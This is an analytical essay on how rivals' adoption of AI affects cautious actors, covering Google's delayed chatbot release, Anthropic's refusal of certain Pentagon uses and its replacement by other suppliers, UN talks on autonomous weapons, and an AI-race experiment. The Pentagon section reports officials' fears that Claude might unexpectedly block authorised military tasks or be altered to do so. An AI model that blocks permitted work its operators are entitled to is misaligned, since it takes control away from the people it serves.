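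Jabarian and Henkel roughly estimate that, in a high-wage market, a human interview costs $6.37 and an AI one as little as $1.30, plus $10,000 to set the system up. On these figures, the cautious company would spend about $113,000 more on interviews in the first year, which is small compared with the wages of the more than a thousand people it would be hiring. A firm that interviews 50 people a year would save about $250 a year by switching and would take roughly forty years to recover the set-up cost.

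## Unequal stakes: Google's unreleased chatbot and ChatGPT

Google's caution over chatbots let a start-up take the lead in a new market, a far bigger loss than the little extra a cautious employer may spend on interviews. Google had a working chatbot by 2020 but did not offer the public an open-ended one until March 2023, nearly four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Executives feared for Google's reputation, but they also doubted the chatbot's reliability, and it threatened the company's search business. Google lost users and researchers because of the delay, but by late 2026 its models were again among the strongest available.

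### From Meena to Bard

In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within a day users had prompted it to post racist messages and praise Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it. According to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report in Fox Business, some Google employees feared a repeat when Google engineer Daniel De Freitas began building a chatbot called Meena as a side project. Google described Meena in a research paper in 2020. The team wanted to let outsiders try it in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

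Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the type of model that ChatGPT uses, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Executives allowed experiments but no public demonstration. Pichai asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI.

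In August 2022, Google let people try its chatbot LaMDA in a few structured scenarios. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, says the company had considered releasing a version that May but decided against it when his claim began causing controversy inside Google.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. At a staff meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes CNBC's report of the answer. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively. He and Pichai added that mistakes would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers.

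Google's management nevertheless declared a "code red" that month. Grant and Metz, of the New York Times, reported that Pichai upended the work of many groups, and that staff from research and from trust and safety moved to building AI products. On 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. Only selected testers could use it at first. In a public demonstration that week, Bard got a question about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value, according to Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* In messages that CNBC saw, Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched". Google opened Bard to some of the public on 21 March.

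### Why the same mistake costs an established company more

Google already had trusted products that a bad chatbot could damage. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that Pichai and Dean worried about this. If LaMDA produced hateful or false statements, users might also doubt their search results. OpenAI had no search engine to damage. People also came to Google for correct answers, so a confident falsehood from Google would disappoint them more than the same falsehood from a start-up's experiment.

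Google also had much more money at stake. Alphabet took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising. If a chatbot scandal had driven away 1% of that, it would have cost the company $2.8 billion a year. A start-up with little revenue could attract millions of users and lose almost nothing if some of them complained. In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told Kantrowitz that OpenAI hardly cared about public relations. He said it released what it thought was reasonable and then worked with its users to improve it.

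The two companies' early experience seems to confirm the difference in stakes. ChatGPT's errors were well known within days, but it still had an estimated 100 million monthly users by the following spring. Bard gave one wrong answer in public, about a telescope, and Alphabet lost about 8% of its value. However, this compares users with investors, who may have cared less about the error than about the sign that Google was unprepared for a serious competitor.

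Microsoft was also a huge company and had suffered the Tay scandal, but it put a chatbot into its search engine before Google did, so size alone doesn't explain the caution. Microsoft had less to lose in search and more to gain by disrupting it, because Bing had far fewer users than Google's search engine.

### Reputation, safety or search revenue

The people who have explained Google's delay all have an interest in their version. Nemade says that public relations was always "top of mind for leaders" and that Tay weighed heavily on them. He was a product manager whose chatbot never came out, so he might prefer to blame timid executives rather than the product. He also left the project in 2020 and did not witness the later decisions. Shazeer said that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun" (Shazeer and Wang (2023), in *Universally Accessible Intelligence*).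 He was then running Character.AI and talking to one of its investors, who would have been glad to hear that large companies could not compete. After he returned to Google, he praised its leaders and its values.

Pichai puts more weight on safety. In April 2026 he told the podcast Cheeky Pint that the LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". Google lacked a complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to improve a model's answers. He also said that years of work on search had given the company a higher standard for quality. This explanation flatters him, because concern for users sounds better than fear of bad press, but he did not invent it afterwards. Dean had told staff in December 2022 that the technology was not ready for a broad release.

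The remaining explanation is that a chatbot could reduce Google's advertising revenue. Advertising brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told Grant and Metz that "Google has a business model issue". He was running a start-up with similar technology, so he too had reason to describe Google as stuck. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that executives worried about both reputation and search advertising. These worries are hard to separate because users who leave Google out of distrust also stop seeing its advertisements.

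Google's refusal to allow even a small release is the best evidence that reputation mattered separately from lost revenue or harm to users. A trial of Meena with a limited group would have cost Google almost no search advertising revenue and could have harmed only a few people, but it could still have produced an embarrassing screenshot. Google says that it barred wider releases for various reasons over the years, so reputation may not have decided every case.

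ChatGPT's launch did not make LaMDA safer or solve the advertising problem, but it gave Google more to lose by waiting and probably made a release less embarrassing. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* predicted in December 2022 that ChatGPT would draw criticism that Google would otherwise have received, and would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots. If so, the penalty for following was smaller than the penalty for going first, as the assurance game in the two-competitor model requires.

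Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". That label protects a company's reputation without correcting the product's wrong answers. The report, carried by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), also describes a December meeting at which Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, discussed the scores that products needed for release. Child safety still required 100%, but she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, where the company might once have waited for 99%.

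In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended that Google block Bard's release. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment proceeded, and that she had added risks to the document. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reprints both accounts. In both, safety staff had real objections that no longer stopped a release once Google had a competitor.

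Some of the change might have come anyway. Google says it had steadily improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy, and Pichai says the company was already working out how to release it. Elizabeth Reid, a Google search executive, testified in an antitrust case that Bard was not a rushed response to Microsoft and that Google had hesitated earlier because chatbots made mistakes. But the government had accused Google of monopolising search, so the company had a reason to deny that it acted only when a rival forced it to. Nemade is convinced that Google would have kept its chatbot private if OpenAI had not acted. The timing supports his view, since Google had refused to release its chatbot for years and then announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release.

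### What the delay cost

Google's most visible loss was the departure of two researchers who wanted to release their work. In 2024 it paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring one of them, Shazeer, back (International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*). That is slightly less than the hypothetical 1% of annual revenue that a scandal might have cost, so the caution could have been worthwhile even after counting this payment. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Shazeer left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI.

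Google also let a competitor become the default chatbot for many people. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to Built In's *AI Saved Google From an Antitrust Breakup. But at What Cost?* Google lost at most that many users by waiting, and probably far fewer. People who had worked on LaMDA thought it was better than ChatGPT, but Pichai's description of a toxic, partly trained system suggests that an early release could have failed as Tay did.

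Google's search business survived. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the judge in the antitrust case, found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing Google's search engine. He also spared the company the harshest penalties because AI had become a growing threat to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). Google's late start in chatbots may have helped it in court, since it might have found Mehta harder to persuade if it had dominated chatbots as well as search, though nobody at Google could have planned this in 2020.

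Some of the dangers that worried Google's staff also proved real. Gennai's team had warned that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them. Futurism reports that Character.AI, which released the kind of chatbot that Google would not, has since settled lawsuits over teenage suicides linked to its chatbots. An earlier release by Google could have led to similar harm on a larger scale.

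### Faster releases and a changing lead

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said the company was too timid about releasing AI. It has since become much quicker, although it still releases some models in stages. It showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and gave everyone access on 13 October. Meena's successor had taken about three years to go from research paper to public release. A limited first stage lets an established company find mistakes before its whole audience sees them, which is roughly what the Meena team had proposed.

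Google's position has changed several times since Bard. Pichai admits that the company was behind on the most advanced language models, and thinks outsiders recognised its recovery with Gemini 2.5 in 2025. By August 2026 it was behind again. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that a flagship model was months late and several leading researchers had left, while OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger systems. Axios does not blame the second slump on fear for Google's reputation, so a company can evidently fall behind without being cautious.

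It lasted only a few months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the new model 53 points on an index of AI capability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class. By 18 November Google had released four models in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, 61 points and ranked it third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

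Google's late start with chatbots, then, did no lasting damage to the quality of its models. But users are harder to win back than a place in a ranking, because people who are used to one chatbot may not switch to another that is only slightly better. Few companies could afford to catch up as Google did. It designs its own AI chips, and Pichai says its annual capital spending has grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion. Google had much to lose because of its search business, but that business also helped pay for its recovery. A small company that held back for the same reason might run out of money before it could catch up.

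## Replacing the supplier that refuses military work

Google could still enter the chatbot market late because millions of users were each making their own choice. A company that refuses military work may lose its whole contract at once, because the customer can sign with a competitor the same day. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. By October the Pentagon had reportedly replaced Anthropic's models, but in November Anthropic held the largest stock market listing on record.

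Substitution happens when a supplier rules out some use of its product and the buyer moves the contract to another company that agrees to do the work. If the new product is just as good, the refusal changes who earns the money but not what the buyer does. If it is worse or takes months to install, the refusal weakens or delays the work. Refusal prevents the work only if every capable supplier refuses.

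When there are several suppliers, they seldom all refuse. Suppose four companies can do a job, one refuses, and each of the others has a 50% chance of refusing too. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is one in eight. Real companies watch one another, so one refusal could encourage others, but companies may become less willing to refuse if they see the buyer punish the first one that did.

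### Google and Project Maven

Google worked on Project Maven, a program the Pentagon started in 2017 that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. When the work became public in 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

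Emails published by the New York Times are unusually direct evidence that Google worried about its reputation. In them, Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist at Google's cloud business, warned colleagues to avoid "at ALL COSTS" any mention of AI when they publicised the contract, because she feared that the media would use it to damage Google. Google did the work while few people knew about it and withdrew after its staff and the public found out. However, many of the employees whose protests created this reputational problem for Google's managers objected to the work on principle.

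Maven continued after Google left, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work. In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a contract of up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help commanders find targets. The Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion the next year. Google would not necessarily have won all of that money, because the system had grown far beyond the original drone project.

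In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. There is no public sign that the promise stopped the military from doing anything Maven was meant to do, though it kept Google's own staff out of that work.

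### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Palantir later built Anthropic's model, Claude, into Maven. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, and Claude was the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

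In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered his officials to put the term "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the term. Amodei refused on 26 February.

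The Pentagon's practical complaint was that the limits of the two exclusions were unclear. A senior official told Axios that the military could neither negotiate each doubtful case with a supplier nor risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a task. The official also said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic flatly denied this.

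In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each exclusion. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current AI was too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable but the Pentagon had not accepted.

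On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. The government had never before applied the label to an American company, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*. Hegseth also declared that military contractors could not do any commercial business with Anthropic, which could have cost the company much of its revenue from private customers.

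### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its deal for classified work that same night. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are the limits Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI said it had opposed the designation of Anthropic and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

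The two companies tried to enforce their limits differently. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid the two uses outright. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and added other safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, under safety software that it controls, and its own security-cleared staff monitor the work. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the deal does not allow.

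The published wording on weapons forbids less than Anthropic's exclusion did. It bars the AI from directing autonomous weapons on its own wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over lethal force, which does not clearly require a person to approve every target. OpenAI says later changes in law or policy would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. Outsiders would need the full text to check this, but in March neither party would release it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

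Critics soon noticed that the first version did not clearly rule out buying Americans' data, which was Amodei's main example. On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the parties had agreed on the language but not formally signed it.

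Some critics objected to the amendment's wording. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not regard compiling dossiers from government and commercial databases as "surveillance." A former Pentagon official said the word "intentionally" would excuse almost anything. Carson helped found a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so neither is neutral. But anyone can check these objections against the amendment's text.

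Anthropic's refusal may therefore have influenced the terms of its replacement's contract. The public dispute drew attention to the purchase of data, and OpenAI added a clause about it within days. This is more than Google seems to have achieved by leaving Maven. However, the Pentagon uses several suppliers. Even if OpenAI's limits hold, the Pentagon can use another company's model for whatever OpenAI forbids, if that company's contract allows it. Axios reported in February that one of Anthropic's three main competitors had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for both classified and unclassified work.

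### Whether a supplier should limit an elected government

The strongest argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. If a few companies control an important technology and set the same limits on its use, they can in effect make military policy for the country. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, expressed this view in a post quoted by MeriTalk, writing that military authority and operational control "belong to the Commander-in-Chief and Department of ...".

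Amodei accepts that the government makes military decisions and may choose suppliers closer to its own views. He claims only that Anthropic may decide what it sells. On this account, the democratic argument justifies replacing Anthropic with another supplier, but not punishing it for refusing. He also points out that the Pentagon threatened both to label Anthropic a security risk and to force it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude is essential to national security.

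The phrase "any lawful use" also leaves much of the decision to the executive branch, which interprets the law on its own conduct, often in secret. Semafor's reporter called Anthropic's trouble "a self-inflicted wound", partly on the grounds that domestic surveillance by the Pentagon is already illegal. That depends on what counts as surveillance. Senator Ron Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analysed Americans' location and browsing data for years, and its lawyers had approved the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of location data. If the Pentagon's lawyers are right, a contract that allows all lawful uses would not prevent such purchases or the analysis of the data.

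Congress could settle the matter by forbidding or explicitly allowing such uses. Elected politicians would then decide, as the Pentagon's supporters want, but the military would not set its own limits.

### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had issued it under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring contractors from dealing with the company.

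On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

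Anthropic said that its models were too unreliable to choose whom to kill. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao treated the same unpredictability as a reason for the military to distrust Claude. But every advanced model is unpredictable to some degree, including the models that replaced Claude, so this can't by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The majority worried more specifically that Anthropic might deliberately restrict its product.

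On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned three major rulings of this kind since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. In early December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's other business.

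### How completely the Pentagon replaced Claude

In February the senior official admitted to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (by early September). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified work had moved. Maven had changed over months earlier. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that a month after Michael's statement, Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations.

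The military kept using Claude during the changeover. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered the models at nominal cost so that troops would not lose them during major combat operations. This limited the harm to the military, but it also reduced whatever bargaining power Anthropic had from being hard to replace.

Michael told reporters that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. He and Sankar have reason to describe the change as painless, since Michael's department ordered it and Sankar's company had to carry it out. Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on those systems, such as the lack of AI agents, so his comparison doesn't show that the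 replacement models are worse.

Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon now has several suppliers and can more easily replace the next one that refuses. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and investors began calling defence AI start-ups they had previously overlooked.

The replacement is clearest for ordinary work, such as intelligence analysis and planning, which Anthropic had been willing to do. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon now uses AI for the two things Anthropic ruled out, and Semafor reported that it was unclear whether the military had ever wanted to. If it hadn't, Anthropic lost all its military work over uses that would not have happened anyway, and the Pentagon spent more than six months replacing a product to gain permission for them.

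### What the refusal cost and what it earned

The contract itself was a small loss. Kahn reports that in February Anthropic expected revenue of at least $18 billion for the year, so the $200 million contract would have been about 1% of that even if all of it had fallen in 2026. The designation put far more revenue at risk because many of Anthropic's business customers also sell to the military. In court filings, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By September, Anthropic was saying that the designation had cost it billions. It has reason to make its losses look large because it is suing over them, and it has not published a breakdown.

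This punishment changes the incentives in the two-competitor model, where an abstainer loses only the business that its rival takes. At a 70% chance of discovery, the abstainer would lose 3 by staying out and 3.5 by following the rival, so it stayed out. If a buyer imposed an extra loss of 1 on any supplier that refused, the loss from staying out would rise to 4, and following would become the better choice even though the public's view of AI had not changed.

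The public largely rewarded Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the US the day after the designation, and many people deleted ChatGPT. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and according to Townhall, almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed it. Employees of both companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned in March and said that OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also admitted to rushing it, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

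It is hard to tell how much this goodwill was worth. Anthropic earns most of its money from selling software to businesses, so a surge in downloads of its free app brings in little directly. It may have gained more in recruitment, because a few skilled researchers can matter a great deal to an AI company, and many such researchers dislike military work. Semafor suggested that a reputation for principle might also help sales to businesses, as some believe it helped Apple after the company refused to unlock a terrorist suspect's iPhone for the FBI.

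Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, shortly before the dispute came to a head. It went public on 19 November and ended that day valued at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). This shows that a supplier can refuse its government, be officially blacklisted and still prosper.

The record listing does not show that refusing was profitable. Demand for AI was rising quickly, and businesses had been adopting Claude for programming well before the dispute. The refusal cost shareholders $50 billion if Anthropic would have been worth $1.8 trillion without the dispute, but earned them $150 billion if it would have been worth $1.6 trillion, and the share price is the same either way. The courts also strongly influenced the outcome, because Lin blocked the ban that would have driven away military contractors.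 The same refusal might have ruined a smaller company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its sales and could not afford months of litigation.

### Reputation, conviction or technical doubt

The case is an example of reputational caution losing only if Anthropic held back to protect its reputation, and the evidence for that is mixed. Several facts suggest it acted from conviction. Most of the disputed use would have taken place on classified systems, where the public was unlikely to discover it, so a company that cared only about its image could have quietly accepted the Pentagon's wording in January. According to Amodei, the two uses had never been part of Anthropic's military contracts, so the company did not invent the limits for a public fight. It also kept to them when the government threatened its wider business.

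Technical doubt explains much of Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons. He cited the limits of AI "today" and offered to help improve it, which someone who objected to such weapons on moral grounds would be unlikely to do. Technical doubt can't explain his objection to surveillance, because he feared that AI would be too good at it.

Reputation probably played some part, since leaks were possible and Anthropic's own engineers might have found out. Axios reported in February that some of them were uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all. Amodei could sincerely object to surveillance and also know that many of his staff would leave if he gave in.

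OpenAI's behaviour shows fear for its reputation more clearly. It accepted the Pentagon's general terms, faced a public backlash, and had new wording on surveillance within three days. Semafor describes OpenAI's approach as a way to placate both the Pentagon and its own employees, many of whom were sceptical of military AI. OpenAI still took the military work, so reputational pressure limited how it went ahead but did not stop it.

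### Whether an army can afford restraint

Governments that want to limit their own weapons face a harder version of the problem, because they could lose a war as well as business. A machine can choose a target and fire faster than a person can approve the shot, so an army that waits for approval may lose its weapons before it uses them. Jamming the radio link makes a remotely controlled drone useless, but an autonomous one can carry on. An army that needs a pilot for every drone also can't launch more drones than it has pilots. If these advantages are large enough, each side does better with autonomous weapons whatever the other does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma.

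Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports part of this argument. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) reports that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for manually controlled ones. At the midpoints of those ranges, hitting 100 targets would take about 670 manually controlled drones or about 130 with autonomous navigation. Few armies could give up that advantage while their enemy had it.

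But in most of these drones, a human picks the target and the software steers the last stretch. The figures are therefore evidence for AI guidance, but provide little evidence for letting AI decide whom to attack. Amodei made the same distinction when he called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and withheld Claude only from fully autonomous ones. Both armies also get around jamming while keeping the pilot in control, by steering drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio signals can't disrupt. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so there is still a case for autonomy, but it weakens the claim that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomy.

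Fox News reports that the US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in its 2026 conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions. If that is true, one of the world's most technologically advanced armies fought a major conflict without giving up human approval. But only the military can confirm this, and a commander who approves hundreds of AI suggestions a day may not examine each one closely. Neither war provides a comparison between an army that uses fully autonomous weapons and one that refuses them, so the central claim remains untested.

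Full autonomy also has military disadvantages. A weapon that misidentifies its targets can kill its owner's troops or hit a neutral country, and an enemy who discovers a flaw can exploit it in every copy at once. An army might therefore avoid full autonomy for its own benefit, even if its opponent doesn't. This would resemble the 70% case in the model, with accidents in place of the public's disapproval. Both this argument and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons weaken as AI becomes more reliable.

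Fear for a country's reputation is unlikely to restrain its army for long once the army believes it might lose. Outsiders would also have trouble catching an offender. A drone that waits for a human command and one that doesn't may differ only in software, so investigators might be unable to tell from the wreckage which kind they had found.

### The talks at the United Nations

Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a treaty, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one,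 according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty repeatedly weakened their text to win the two countries over. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold supports a treaty and is openly scornful of the result, but Jurist reports the same outcome.

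The members gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

Most governments were willing to discuss binding limits, so the vetoes don't show that every government considers restraint a losing strategy. But some of those governments have no prospect of building advanced autonomous weapons and would give up little by signing. The United States and Russia would give up much more, and each would have to trust the other to comply with a rule that is very hard to verify. Løvold thinks supporters should now pursue a treaty outside the convention, where no single country could block it. But the United States and Russia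 could decline to join, and an army that had accepted the limits might then have to fight one that had not.

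## How a rival's adoption changes the conduct of the cautious

When a rival adopts AI, an abstainer can copy the rival, loosen its own rules, carry on as before or advertise the difference. The assurance game in the two-competitor model predicts copying, and in a 2026 experiment people took more risks after an opponent had taken one. Elections provide weaker evidence of copying. In Germany's 2025 campaign, one party used AI images in about half of its Instagram posts, and the other parties did not visibly follow. Two leading AI companies, however, have rewritten their safety policies to take competitors' actions into account.

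### An experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe step at the same time. A safe step moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. Unsafe steps also earned more points immediately:

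| Player's choice | If the rival plays safe | If the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player in the 60% group who played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% risk.

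Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and people's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held among the 338 participants they analysed. They added the 10% group later, and its players also did not differ significantly from the others once the race was under way.

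The game's rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe step wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that step carries only a 10% risk, so it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying level. Copying is attractive because the rival can cancel the advantage by taking one unsafe step too.

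Players did seem to copy their opponents. When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not predicted, they found that the opponent's previous move was the best predictor of what a player did next. After an opponent's unsafe move, the odds of a player playing unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high (regression coefficients of 0.61 to 0.64). For a player otherwise equally likely to play safe or unsafe, that would raise the chance of playing unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

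Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just taken an unsafe step against a safe opponent, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

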